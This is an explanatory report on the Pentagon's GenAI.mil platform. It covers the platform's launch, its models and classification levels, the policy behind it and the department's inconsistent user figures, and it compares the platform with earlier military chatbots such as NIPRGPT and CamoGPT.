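# GenAI.mil: the Pentagon's generative AI platform, its 1.7 million users and its new models

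## What GenAI.mil is and what was announced

GenAI.mil is the website through which the US Defense Department gives its military, civilian and contractor staff access to commercial AI models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Google's Gemini. On 30 June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the AWS Summit in Washington, a conference of Amazon's cloud business, that the site had reached 1.7 million users. The news site Defense One reported this on 2 July, though its headline put the figure at "almost" 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

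The rest of the statement appears in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the trade site ExecutiveGov. Users had built more than 100,000 custom agents, which are AI assistants set up with instructions and documents for a recurring task. New models were to come, and the department was also "looking at" taking the site to higher classification levels, meaning networks that carry secrets. In the remarks Edwards quotes, Stanley gave no date for either plan and did not commit to the higher classification levels.

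In another account of the same talk, GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley puts the number differently, saying the department has 3.3 million users of its systems "and over half of them have touched it". That sounds like a count of everyone who has ever opened the site, even if they have rarely used it since.

Not much of this was new in June. Officials had already given the figure of more than 100,000 agents in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The wish to put the models on classified networks dates from January. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, so its own documents from late 2025 onwards appear under that name.)

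### The models, the users and the offices in charge

Gemini, ChatGPT and similar products run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, so that a person can type a request and get back a summary, a draft letter or computer code. The model produces likely text, which can be false. When it presents a false statement as fact, specialists call this a hallucination.

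A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. A model that qualifies at release may stop qualifying within months, which matters a good deal to an organisation that buys slowly.

The Department of War's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), describes the department's remedy for hallucinations. Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a chosen set of sources for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which answers from them. The product can also draw on Google Search in this way. The department promised that these methods "ensure outputs are reliable", which overstates their reliability, because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misread the right one. According to an article from Joint Base San Antonio on the new site, the tool itself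 displays a reminder to double-check everything it provides.

All of the department's civilians, contractors and military personnel may use GenAI.mil from their government computers, and the department offers free training. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the site in a message to the whole workforce, writing "I expect every member of the department to log in" and to start using the tool immediately. Within two months, five of the six military branches had declared the site their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Because the user count grew under Hegseth's instruction, it isn't comparable to the growth of a consumer app that people choose for themselves.

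Two offices share the work. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the department's research and engineering office, built the platform. Emil Michael, whom the press often calls the Pentagon's chief technology officer, heads that office as under secretary. Stanley has led the second office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), since January 2026. The CDAO lists GenAI.mil among its projects on its website and runs a GenAI.mil Task Force to get units to use the platform. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) names the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps among the units the task force has helped.

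### What users may type into it, and who approves that

The site is for unclassified work. Unclassified information includes not only public information but also controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to protect. The Department of Defense grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL) to decide which computers may hold which data. The 2016 version of its cloud security guide sets out four levels. The numbering has gaps because the department merged levels 1 and 3 of an older scheme into levels 2 and 4.

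| Level | Data that a cloud service at this level may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and unclassified information that needs only minimal access control |
| IL4 | CUI |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| IL7 | Absent from the guide; officials use the term for the most highly classified systems |

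The department certified all tools on GenAI.mil for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) and Impact Level 5 (IL5). A contracting officer can paste in a controlled procurement file and ask for a summary, but doing the same with a Secret document would be a security breach.

The Department of War uses the term IL7 without defining it in announcements such as *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (1 May 2026). The 2016 guide covers systems only up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains these guides, and its newer *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) leaves missions above Secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term", which seems about right. Readers can take it as shorthand for systems above Secret, but are unlikely to find a public list of requirements for it,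 as they can for IL5 or IL6.

Moving from IL5 to IL6 is a large step because of the physical requirements. According to Microsoft's guide for cloud customers, *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, an IL6 service must run on dedicated machines in buildings approved for classified work and connect only to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret data. Taking GenAI.mil to a "higher classification level" therefore means installing a second copy of the models inside a closed system and keeping it up to date as well.

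Security approval is also required. For a cloud service, DISA first checks the product against the guide and, if satisfied, issues a provisional authorization at a given Impact Level, so other parts of the department don't have to repeat the whole check. The official responsible for a system then assesses the remaining risk in that system's use of the service. If the official accepts the risk, the system receives an authority to operate (ATO), the formal permission to run on the department's networks.

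Stanley told the summit that an ATO can take as long as two years, so the software or model may be out of date before anyone in the field sees it. GovCIO Media reported that the department is piloting AI agents that would write the compliance documents. This could save a lot of writing time, but in his reported remarks Stanley did not say how much of the two years is spent on writing and how much on officials deciding what risk they will accept.

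### The policy behind the site

On 14 July 2025, before GenAI.mil launched, the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the department may spend under a contract, so it does not show how much the company has received. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for military and administrative work. In these workflows, a model carries out a chain of tasks with some independence. The phrase "commercial-first approach" appears in the release, and Edwards uses it for the procurement strategy Stanley presented a year later.

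The name GenAI.mil does not appear in that announcement. At the time, staff used generative AI through several separate systems, such as an Army workspace running on a product called Ask Sage. But the four contractors match the plan for the site. In Lane's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, an Air Force article on the launch, program manager Maj. Gage Egierski lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies whose models the platform would provide. Only Google had a model there on launch day, and Anthropic later came into dispute with the department over limits on the use of its model, Claude.

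Also in July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a broad programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The department's launch release presented GenAI.mil as its way of delivering on the plan. The site's targets come from a narrower document, the AI Acceleration Strategy. This six-page memorandum from Hegseth is dated 9 January 2026, a month after the launch, and was made public three days later.

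In the memorandum, Department of War (2026), Hegseth orders seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader. Three concern warfighting, including one on AI agents for battle management, and two concern intelligence. The other two, GenAI.mil and a companion project on building agents for office workflows, are for the department's everyday business. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models "at all classification levels". The public summary, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gives the same aim in the cloud guide's terms, IL5 "and above", and names Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of the models.

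Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, where he also named Stanley to the post. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him promising leading models on every unclassified and classified network "very soon". Stanley's wording in June, "looking at", was less confident.

Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth directs the CDAO to make arrangements with suppliers so the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Because approval can take up to two years, the memorandum lists ATOs among the "blockers" and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how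 closely a model's behavior matches its users' intentions. Imperfect alignment is mostly a nuisance in a tool that drafts memos, but his statement also applies to the battle-management project.

Another clause required every contract through which the department buys AI services to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law permits. Anthropic objected to this standard.

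The memorandum also helps to explain why officials keep announcing user numbers. Hegseth tells the CDAO to create metrics for "AI system usage and mission impact" and to base future funding mainly on them. Usage is easier to measure than impact. On 6 July, within a week of Stanley's talk, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that the department's 1 May release had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. Her criticism is nearly fair. The release also claims that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but it names no such task and gives no measurement. The figures reported from Stanley's talk are also limited, because they count people and agents without measuring the work.

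### An error in the July coverage

On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX (included because it now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. Edwards, citing Defense One, wrote incorrectly that GenAI.mil already hosted products from the first seven at IL6 and IL7. Those seven names come from the agreements. The department's release mentioned GenAI.mil as an example of how fast staff were taking up AI, but did not suggest that the eight companies' products were running on it. Breaking Defense described the site as "secure but unclassified" and noted that the department had not said when the models would arrive on classified networks.

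The mistake is easy to make because several of the companies appear in both stories and officials had talked about adding models to GenAI.mil since the day it opened. But a sentence later, Edwards writes that ChatGPT is still due to arrive in July, which hints at the error. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had reported that plan on 16 June. Edwards also counts xAI's Grok among the models already added. Hegseth had promised Grok for January, but in mid-June DefenseScoop (2026) still described both Grok and ChatGPT as awaiting integration. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that they joined the site only on 31 August.

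So on 30 June, Gemini was the only one of these model families available on GenAI.mil, and only for unclassified work. The platform had reached Stanley's figure of 1.7 million users with a single company's models.

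## What the figure of 1.7 million users counts

Stanley's remark in June about people who had "touched" GenAI.mil suggested a count of everyone who had ever used it, and later statements support this reading. The department reported more than 1.7 million unique users when it announced Grok on 31 August, according to MeriTalk. The system counts each unique user once, no matter how often that person logs in. Three weeks later James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people "have used" the site and its models (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

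This kind of total can only rise, because it still includes people who tried the site in December and never went back. To show that GenAI.mil has become part of ordinary work, the department would need to count weekly or daily users. Officials have given figures of both kinds, but both are hard to reconcile with the other published numbers. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people used AI every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure in September that was higher than the all-time total Mazol had given two days earlier.

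### The published counts

Comparisons usually start from 80,000, the number of staff who used generative AI before the site existed. Michael dated that number to December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, when staff had only tools the military had built for itself. If Mazol is right, nobody has published the number of users just before the launch, and it could have been much higher. The percentage in the title of Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, is the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, treated the 80,000 as users of GenAI.mil at its launch, although they were using other systems.

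Accounts of the first month differ too. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, told Nextgov/FCW that the site had 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month. The notes to a January episode of the technology podcast No Priors, on which Michael was the guest, also give more than a million in the first 30 days. But on 9 January, a month after the launch, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's office, put the number at roughly 800,000, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon's Generative AI Push is 'Game-Changing,' Official Says*. He may have been using an older figure. By 2 February, less than eight weeks after the launch, an unnamed official was giving DefenseScoop a figure of 1.1 million, nearly two-thirds of the June total. A week later, the Department of War said in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that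 the site had passed one million.

Growth was slower in the spring, and the reported totals sometimes fell. Parameter, a news site drawing on a Google blog post, reported 1.2 million users in March. Glassman gave the same figure on 23 April in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), but the department's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, told Nextgov/FCW that day that it was 1.3 million. The department repeated 1.3 million on 1 May, as SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* notes. Two weeks later, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee "over 1.2 million". A count of everyone who has ever used a site can't shrink, so his staff had probably written the statement from figures some weeks old, and that kind of lag matters for the later numbers too.

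Some sources also describe the totals as active users. Nextgov/FCW describes Kliger's 1.3 million as "actively" using the site. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse of Google Public Sector for the think tank CNAS, gives 1.7 million "active users". An active user normally means someone who did something within a stated period, such as the past month. Neither source states a period, and both numbers match the running total of everyone who has ever logged in. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, but that was the number who could open it. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) correctly describes the 3 million as people given access.

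The table below gives the main counts. Its last source for May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), relays a LinkedIn post by Michael's office. The figure for 23 June comes from an official notice about a search tool (CDAO, 2026).

| Date | Who gave the figure | Number | What it was said to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
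| Before the launch | Michael; Mazol | 80,000 | Users of any generative AI, in December 2025 (Michael) or January 2025 (Mazol) | DefenseScoop; Harper |
| 9 January 2026 | Glassman | about 800,000 | Unique users since launch | GovCIO Media & Research |
| 2 February | Unnamed official | 1.1 million | "Unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| 10 March | Google | 1.2 million | Personnel who had used the chat tool | Parameter |
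| 23 April | Glassman | over 1.2 million | Discrete users | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Kliger | over 1.3 million | People "actively" using it | Nextgov/FCW |
| 14 May | Stanley | over 1.2 million | "Users" | Stanley |
| 22 May | Michael's office | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | Michael | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | CDAO | over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" it | CDAO |
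| 30 June | Stanley | 1.7 million | Users | Edwards |
| 13 August | Marcuse (Google) | 1.7 million | "Active users" | CNAS |
| 31 August | The department | over 1.7 million | Unique users | MeriTalk |
| 22 September | Mazol | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" it | Harper |
| 22 September | Mazol | about 500,000 | "Power users" | Harper |
| 24 September (date of report) | The Pentagon's top AI officer | over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

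The published total rose by 200,000 between 12 and 30 June, then stayed at 1.7 million for twelve weeks. Rounding could hide some growth, but probably not more than 100,000 people. Almost everyone with a use for the site may already have tried it. Glassman told DefenseScoop in April that use might never reach 100%, because the workforce includes many mechanics and others who don't work at a computer. Alternatively, officials may have kept repeating Stanley's June figure because nobody had given them a new one. The department does not seem to have published a newer total between late September and early December 2026, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

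### How large a share of the workforce

Officials don't agree on the size of the workforce either. The 1.7 million users are 57% of Mazol's 3 million, 52% of the 3.3 million that Stanley mentioned in June and 49% of Michael's 3.5 million. Marcuse puts them at more than 42% of "the total defense population", which implies about 4 million people. So whether "over half" of the department has tried GenAI.mil depends on who is counted. Rogelberg could fairly write that adoption was under half, because in June he divided 1.5 million by 3.5 million and got 43%.

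The right denominator for an office tool would be the number of people who do office work on a government computer, which the department has not published. If Glassman's mechanics make up a large part of the people who have never logged in, the share of desk workers who have tried the site could be well above 57%.

Marcuse, whose employer supplies Gemini to the department, also writes that the largest American companies would envy the department's usage. Rogelberg cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of companies were using AI in May 2026, but a share of companies can't be compared with a share of employees who have logged in at least once.

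### What "every day" would require

Michael made the strongest claim about use on 12 June at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that, of 3.5 million people, 1.5 million were "using AI every day". Constantin reported this as 1.5 million daily users.

Eleven days later the CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million personnel had used GenAI.mil since it opened. If both statements were true, about 94% of everyone who had ever tried the site would have been using it daily, despite leave, shift work, exercises and lack of interest. Michael said "AI" and did not name GenAI.mil, so his figure might include some users of other tools, but that would not explain the discrepancy unless those tools had hundreds of thousands of daily users of their own. The most likely explanation is that Michael had the running total in mind and added "every day" as he spoke.

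The number of prompts, or requests that users typed in, is a separate measure of use. CDO Magazine's figures from May are 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user. That is slightly under two a week over the five and a half months since the launch. Most of these users had joined by early February, so later arrivals do not lower the average by much.

Two a week is an average, and averages hide heavy users. But the total also sets a ceiling on how many people can have used the site on a typical day, because anyone who uses it has to send at least one prompt. There were about 115 working days between the launch and 22 May. If staff sent all 57 million prompts on working days, that is roughly 500,000 prompts a day:

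$$\text{average daily users} \le \text{average daily prompts} \approx \frac{57{,}000{,}000}{115} \approx 500{,}000$$

The real number of daily users must have been much smaller, since people rarely send a chatbot only one prompt. Fifty thousand people sending ten prompts each working day would account for the whole total. For Michael's claim to be true three weeks later, traffic would have had to at least triple, even if each of the 1.5 million people sent only one prompt.

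The office may have combined figures from different dates in the May data. The same LinkedIn post gave 870,000 agent sessions, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) had already cited an official's count of more than 1.1 million by mid-April, at a pace of about 180,000 a week. At that pace, the 870,000 figure would date from early April. The post's figure of 6.9 million document uploads seems to be more recent. Parameter gave over 4 million for March, and at the pace up to then the total would have reached 6.9 million around the middle of May, when the post was fairly new.

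The conclusion also holds with an early April date. The average is then about 2.6 prompts per user per week, and the maximum number of daily users rises to around 700,000, which is still less than half of 1.5 million.

Use may also have been climbing steeply by June, in which case an average since December understates it. Parameter's figure of 40 million prompts by 10 March, or about 650,000 per working day, allows a rough test. If the 57 million is a May number, staff sent only 17 million prompts in the ten weeks after 10 March, about 320,000 per working day, and use was falling. If it is an early April number, they sent about 900,000 per working day, and use had risen by a little under 40%. Even the higher rate is too low to support Michael's claim. The CDAO's notice of 23 June put the total at "tens of millions of prompts", which in ordinary English means fewer than 100 million. Taken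 literally, that caps the average since launch at about 740,000 prompts per working day, or a little over two per user per week. A phrase in a press notice is weak evidence, but this one doesn't suggest a surge.

### Half a million power users

Mazol's estimate in September is more modest and more believable. Of the 1.7 million, he said, "I would say we've got about half a million power users", meaning people who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day" in their jobs. Half a million is 29% of those who have ever used GenAI.mil. It is 17% of the workforce if that numbers 3 million, or 14% if it numbers 3.5 million.

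The wording suggests that the figure is an estimate. Harper's account does not give a threshold for a power user, such as a number of days per month, or indicate whether the figure came from the system's logs. Even so, the figure is the closest thing to a public figure for regular use, and it is a third of what Michael had claimed for June.

Half a million daily users is also too many to fit the spring's usage figures. The site averaged 500,000 prompts per working day up to May, so one prompt from each daily user would have accounted for all of them, with none from the other 800,000 people who had tried the site by then. At a more realistic five prompts each, daily users would have sent 2.5 million a day, five times the average. Mazol's estimate can therefore be right only if use grew a great deal over the summer, or if "pretty much every day" includes people who log in once or twice a week.

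Growth on that scale is possible. Google's models had improved, users had had months to learn what the tool was good for, and ChatGPT and Grok had arrived three weeks before Mazol spoke. The number of documents processed shows little sign of it, though. In August, Marcuse reported more than 11 million processed documents, or between six and seven per user in eight months. Even if half a million power users had supplied all of them, that would be fewer than three each per month. But many uses of a chatbot, such as rewording an email, involve no document.

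### More weekly users than users

Graham's report for Defense One came out two days after Mazol spoke. According to its headline, a top defense official said GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. According to the summary beneath it, the Pentagon's top AI officer "also" spoke against a slowdown in AI development, so the figure presumably comes from that officer, Stanley.

Anyone who uses a site in a given week is also one of its all-time users, so a weekly figure of 2 million and an all-time figure of 1.7 million can't both be correct counts of people on the same date.

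The two figures could both be right if Mazol's total was out of date. Stanley's testimony in May shows that official statements do sometimes include old figures, and the 1.7 million figure was almost three months old by then. The launch of ChatGPT and Grok could have brought in several hundred thousand new users during September, since Google says the original launch brought in half a million in a week. But this is only a partial explanation. If the all-time total had reached, say, 2.2 million, then nine out of ten people who had ever tried the site would have used it in that one week, a rate that few workplace tools other than email come close to.

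The other possibility is that the 2 million does not count separate people. The site has three products, so a person who opened Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok might be counted three times if each supplier reports its own users and the department adds them up. Adding up daily users would also inflate a weekly figure, since 400,000 people who logged in on each of five working days would be counted as 2 million. That 400,000 would be fairly close to Mazol's half a million power users. This explanation is a guess, but it seems more plausible than two-thirds of a workforce of 3 million, which includes mechanics, using a chatbot in a single week. Until the department explains the number, it is safer not to treat it as a count of people.

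### What an order to log in does to the count

In December, Hegseth told the whole workforce to log in. A single visit satisfies that order, so its most direct effect is to raise the number of people who have ever used the site. Some of the 500,000 people who came in the first week were surely curious, and others will have visited once because they were told to, but both groups count equally toward the total.

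Officials disagree about how much pressure staff are under to use GenAI.mil. Kliger told Nextgov/FCW in April that the growth had been "organic", since the department offers the tools and does not prescribe how to use them. On the same day Glassman said of the staff that "they're pressurized to use it", and told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. A Navy spokesperson had already called it "the mandated platform" for all the service's users. Kliger's description may be fair for what people do on the site, but it doesn't fit the pressure on them to start using it.

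Michael argued that the demand was real because many staff already used AI in their private lives and knew what it could do, so the department only had to make it available. The training figures support him a little, because taking a course requires more effort than logging in. Stanley testified that more than 30,000 people had received training by mid-May, and Michael said in June that 50,000 had signed up and that there was a waiting list. Still, 50,000 is about 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed that day.

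Moving other services onto the site can also raise the count. The CDAO scheduled its policy search engine, GAMECHANGER, to move to GenAI.mil on 26 June, four days before Stanley's talk. The engine covers more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and Stanley said the move would help bring it new customers. A lawyer who visits GenAI.mil only to look up a regulation may now count as a user, though the notice does not say whether the CDAO counts such visits.

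### What would settle regular use

The most useful figure to release would be a weekly count, starting in December, of people who sent at least one prompt, with anyone who used several models counted once. Unlike the total that officials quote, this count could fall, so it would show whether people kept using the platform after the initial rush. It would also show whether ChatGPT and Grok brought in new users or only gave existing ones more choice.

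Retention figures would help show whether people use the site out of habit or because they were ordered to. The department could publish the share of people who first logged in during December, when the order was new, and also used the site in June. A share of 60% would mean the order pushed people towards something they wanted, while 15% would mean most of the early growth was compliance. The department could also publish the median number of prompts per user, which a few heavy users can't raise as they can an average, and break the figures down by type of job.

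The Pentagon should be able to provide all this. The site already keeps each user's chat history, according to CDO Magazine, and counting unique users requires telling them apart. Officials have published one figure of roughly this kind, the 180,000 agent sessions a week that Breaking Defense reported in April. Breaking Defense defined a session as one user using one agent once, so at most 180,000 people used an agent in an average week, or about 14% of the 1.3 million users at the time.

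## Gemini and the replacement of earlier military chatbots

Officials give 80,000 users as the starting point for GenAI.mil's growth, which seems far too low. More than 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot open to all the services, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Both numbers could be right if 80,000 was the number of people using such tools in a single month. Michael and Mazol may also have been repeating an old count, since NIPRGPT passed 80,000 users within three months of its launch in June 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Growth from 700,000 to Michael's 1.5 million would be a little more than a doubling, far less than the 1,775% in Rogelberg's title.

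Many of the people who tried GenAI.mil in its first weeks had probably used an earlier military chatbot, and some of them would soon lose access to it.

### The chatbots that came first

In August 2023, the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out where language models would help and what could go wrong. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists hallucinations, security weaknesses and poor testing methods among the risks, and adds that even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. The office advised buying commercial models and keeping the department's own research for tasks where those fell short. In the meantime, it wanted to expand NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT quickly so that staff would stop typing government information into public chatbots.

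Task Force Lima sorted hundreds of work processes into 15 areas of use before it ended in December 2024. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell replaced it and built GenAI.mil a year later. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* gives the cell's starting budget as $100 million, including $35 million for four pilots with frontier models and about $40 million for small businesses. This money was for experiments, so it doesn't show what GenAI.mil cost.

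NIPRGPT takes its name from NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory built it and, according to the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, offered it at no extra cost to units or users. People could upload documents to a private workspace and ask questions about them, and the system had approval to handle CUI at IL5. The Air Force never disclosed which models it ran on, though Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions reports that it used Gemini and Claude.

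The Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT chatbot from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was spending public money to copy products already on sale. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), published three months after the block, apparently responded to the Army's concerns by listing independent security assessments and tests by a certified "red team" of friendly hackers.

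The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping the service's own chatbot, CamoGPT, in 2024 with a team that the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* puts at three service members, four contracted developers and a contracted technical lead. Thousands of people used it daily, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026), and it could handle some classified information as well as CUI. According to a listing on the procurement site Tradewind AI, users could share workspaces, ask questions about an uploaded spreadsheet, and define tools for their own tasks. The team also hoped for a model that could work with Army acronyms and doctrine, which general commercial models often handle badly.

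In May 2025 the Army added a commercial product, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on Ask Sage. Ask Sage can use models from more than one company. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Breaking Defense that several models check each other's answers and conventional software checks them further. The Army's contract has a $49 million ceiling and a five-year ordering period. After a free month, Army organisations paid by the token, the unit AI companies use to measure text.

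About 19,000 people joined in under 45 days, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) notes that the free trial may explain some of the sign-ups. The CDAO then paid $10 million for a year's access for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office.

The Army used its Enterprise LLM Workspace to write the product's launch announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). One calculation in it shows why people should check such text. According to the announcement, the Army updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, a job that would take one person 50,000 hours, "or 5.7 years". That conversion assumes the person works 24 hours a day. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take 25 years.

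By June 2025, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, had lost patience with homemade chatbots. "Everybody was doing a science project", he said, and he argued that the services shouldn't try to replicate what they could buy. The Pentagon took the same approach across the whole department with GenAI.mil.

### The launch on 9 December 2025

Staff who logged in to their government computers on 9 December found a pop-up window with a GenAI.mil logo, a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. DefenseScoop published the account in *The era of GenAI.mil is here* a little over a week after the launch.

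Michael announced the site at a conference the same day and promised that 3 million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) called the implementation details "sparse". Hegseth's video and memorandum confirmed that the site was genuine but gave staff little guidance on what to do there. He ordered everyone to log in and wrote that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings, reports and decisions.

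The department's launch release had promised free training, but people told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or full guide and had only been told not to upload personal data. Lane mentions an online training page in the Air Force's article on the launch, and the Marine Corps pointed its staff to "self-help" material in January. Most likely, some material existed but nobody had taken the workforce through it. That would be a poor start for people who had never used a language model and had been ordered to use one immediately.

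### How Gemini answers a question

A user needs a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a computer on the unclassified network. The basic service is a chat window where the user types a question and can attach PDF, Word or plain-text files.

Gemini answers from these files using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical RAG system splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

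This works well when the answer is in one passage. Suppose a sergeant uploads a 200-page leave regulation and asks how many days a soldier may carry over. If the limit is on page 12 and an exception for deployed soldiers is on page 140, the search may find only the first passage. The model will then report the limit on page 12 accurately, but its answer will be wrong if the soldier is deployed.

Grounding in web search follows the same steps with a different source. Gemini writes search queries, Google's software looks them up in an index of web pages, and the model answers from the results. Google places citation markers next to material drawn from the web so that users can check it.

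Google sells two versions of this service. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* recommends ordinary Google Search grounding for the broadest and freshest results. The enterprise version doesn't log customer data, and it searches only a subset of the web that Google selects for healthcare, finance and government customers and refreshes in full every 24 hours.

The department's release refers to "Google Search", but GenAI.mil probably uses the restricted index. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, which Google last reviewed in September 2026, lists the enterprise version as authorized and explains how to turn off ordinary search grounding. The guide mainly covers IL4, one step below GenAI.mil's level, but the stricter level is unlikely to allow the less controlled service.

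### Does web content make the answers better?

The Department of War claimed at launch that web grounding "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but published no error rates to support this. A defense official who knew the department's earlier language models told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw by default on cached web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn the setting off, but few would know that it existed or why it mattered.

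Google did not answer the specific questions about this. A representative told DefenseScoop that the platform uses "multimodal RAG", meaning retrieval that can handle more than text, and sent a link to a document on how Google curates the index.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the department was talking about hallucinations and the official about accuracy. The public web is full of superseded regulations and half-informed forum posts. If Gemini faithfully summarises a regulation that the Army replaced two years ago, it hasn't hallucinated, but an officer who relies on the summary still has the wrong rule. The official has a good point about military work that needs a verifiable source. But "in any context" goes too far, because a model without web access can only guess or decline when asked about last week's events, and a cited web page is better than a guess.

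The restricted index suits the department's privacy needs, but it may give worse answers. Google Cloud warns in *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist*, a page about a different Google product, that the restricted index may produce lower-quality responses than full Google Search.

The official preferred the older tools' method, in which users picked the documents themselves. A careful GenAI.mil user can do much the same by uploading the right files and turning off web access. In June 2026 the department also moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for a large curated collection of policy documents, to the site from the War Data Platform, another of its shared systems. The CDAO announced this as a move of "policy search capabilities" and did not say whether Gemini can answer from the documents. If it can, that would remove much of the official's objection for policy questions. If it can't,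 users still have to find the right document and give it to Gemini.

### What the first users said

DefenseScoop's December article is the best public account of how staff received the site. It draws on interviews with "multiple" current and former personnel, most of them anonymous because they had no permission to talk to the press. These interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how many of the department's 3 million people had it.

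The warmest praise for Gemini came from people who used it for a specific task. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures for the whole company by drafting an outline, telling the model what to include and checking the result. Gemini covered points the corporal hadn't thought of. A senior Army official called it one of the best models the department had supplied, if not the best, because its answers read more like natural language.

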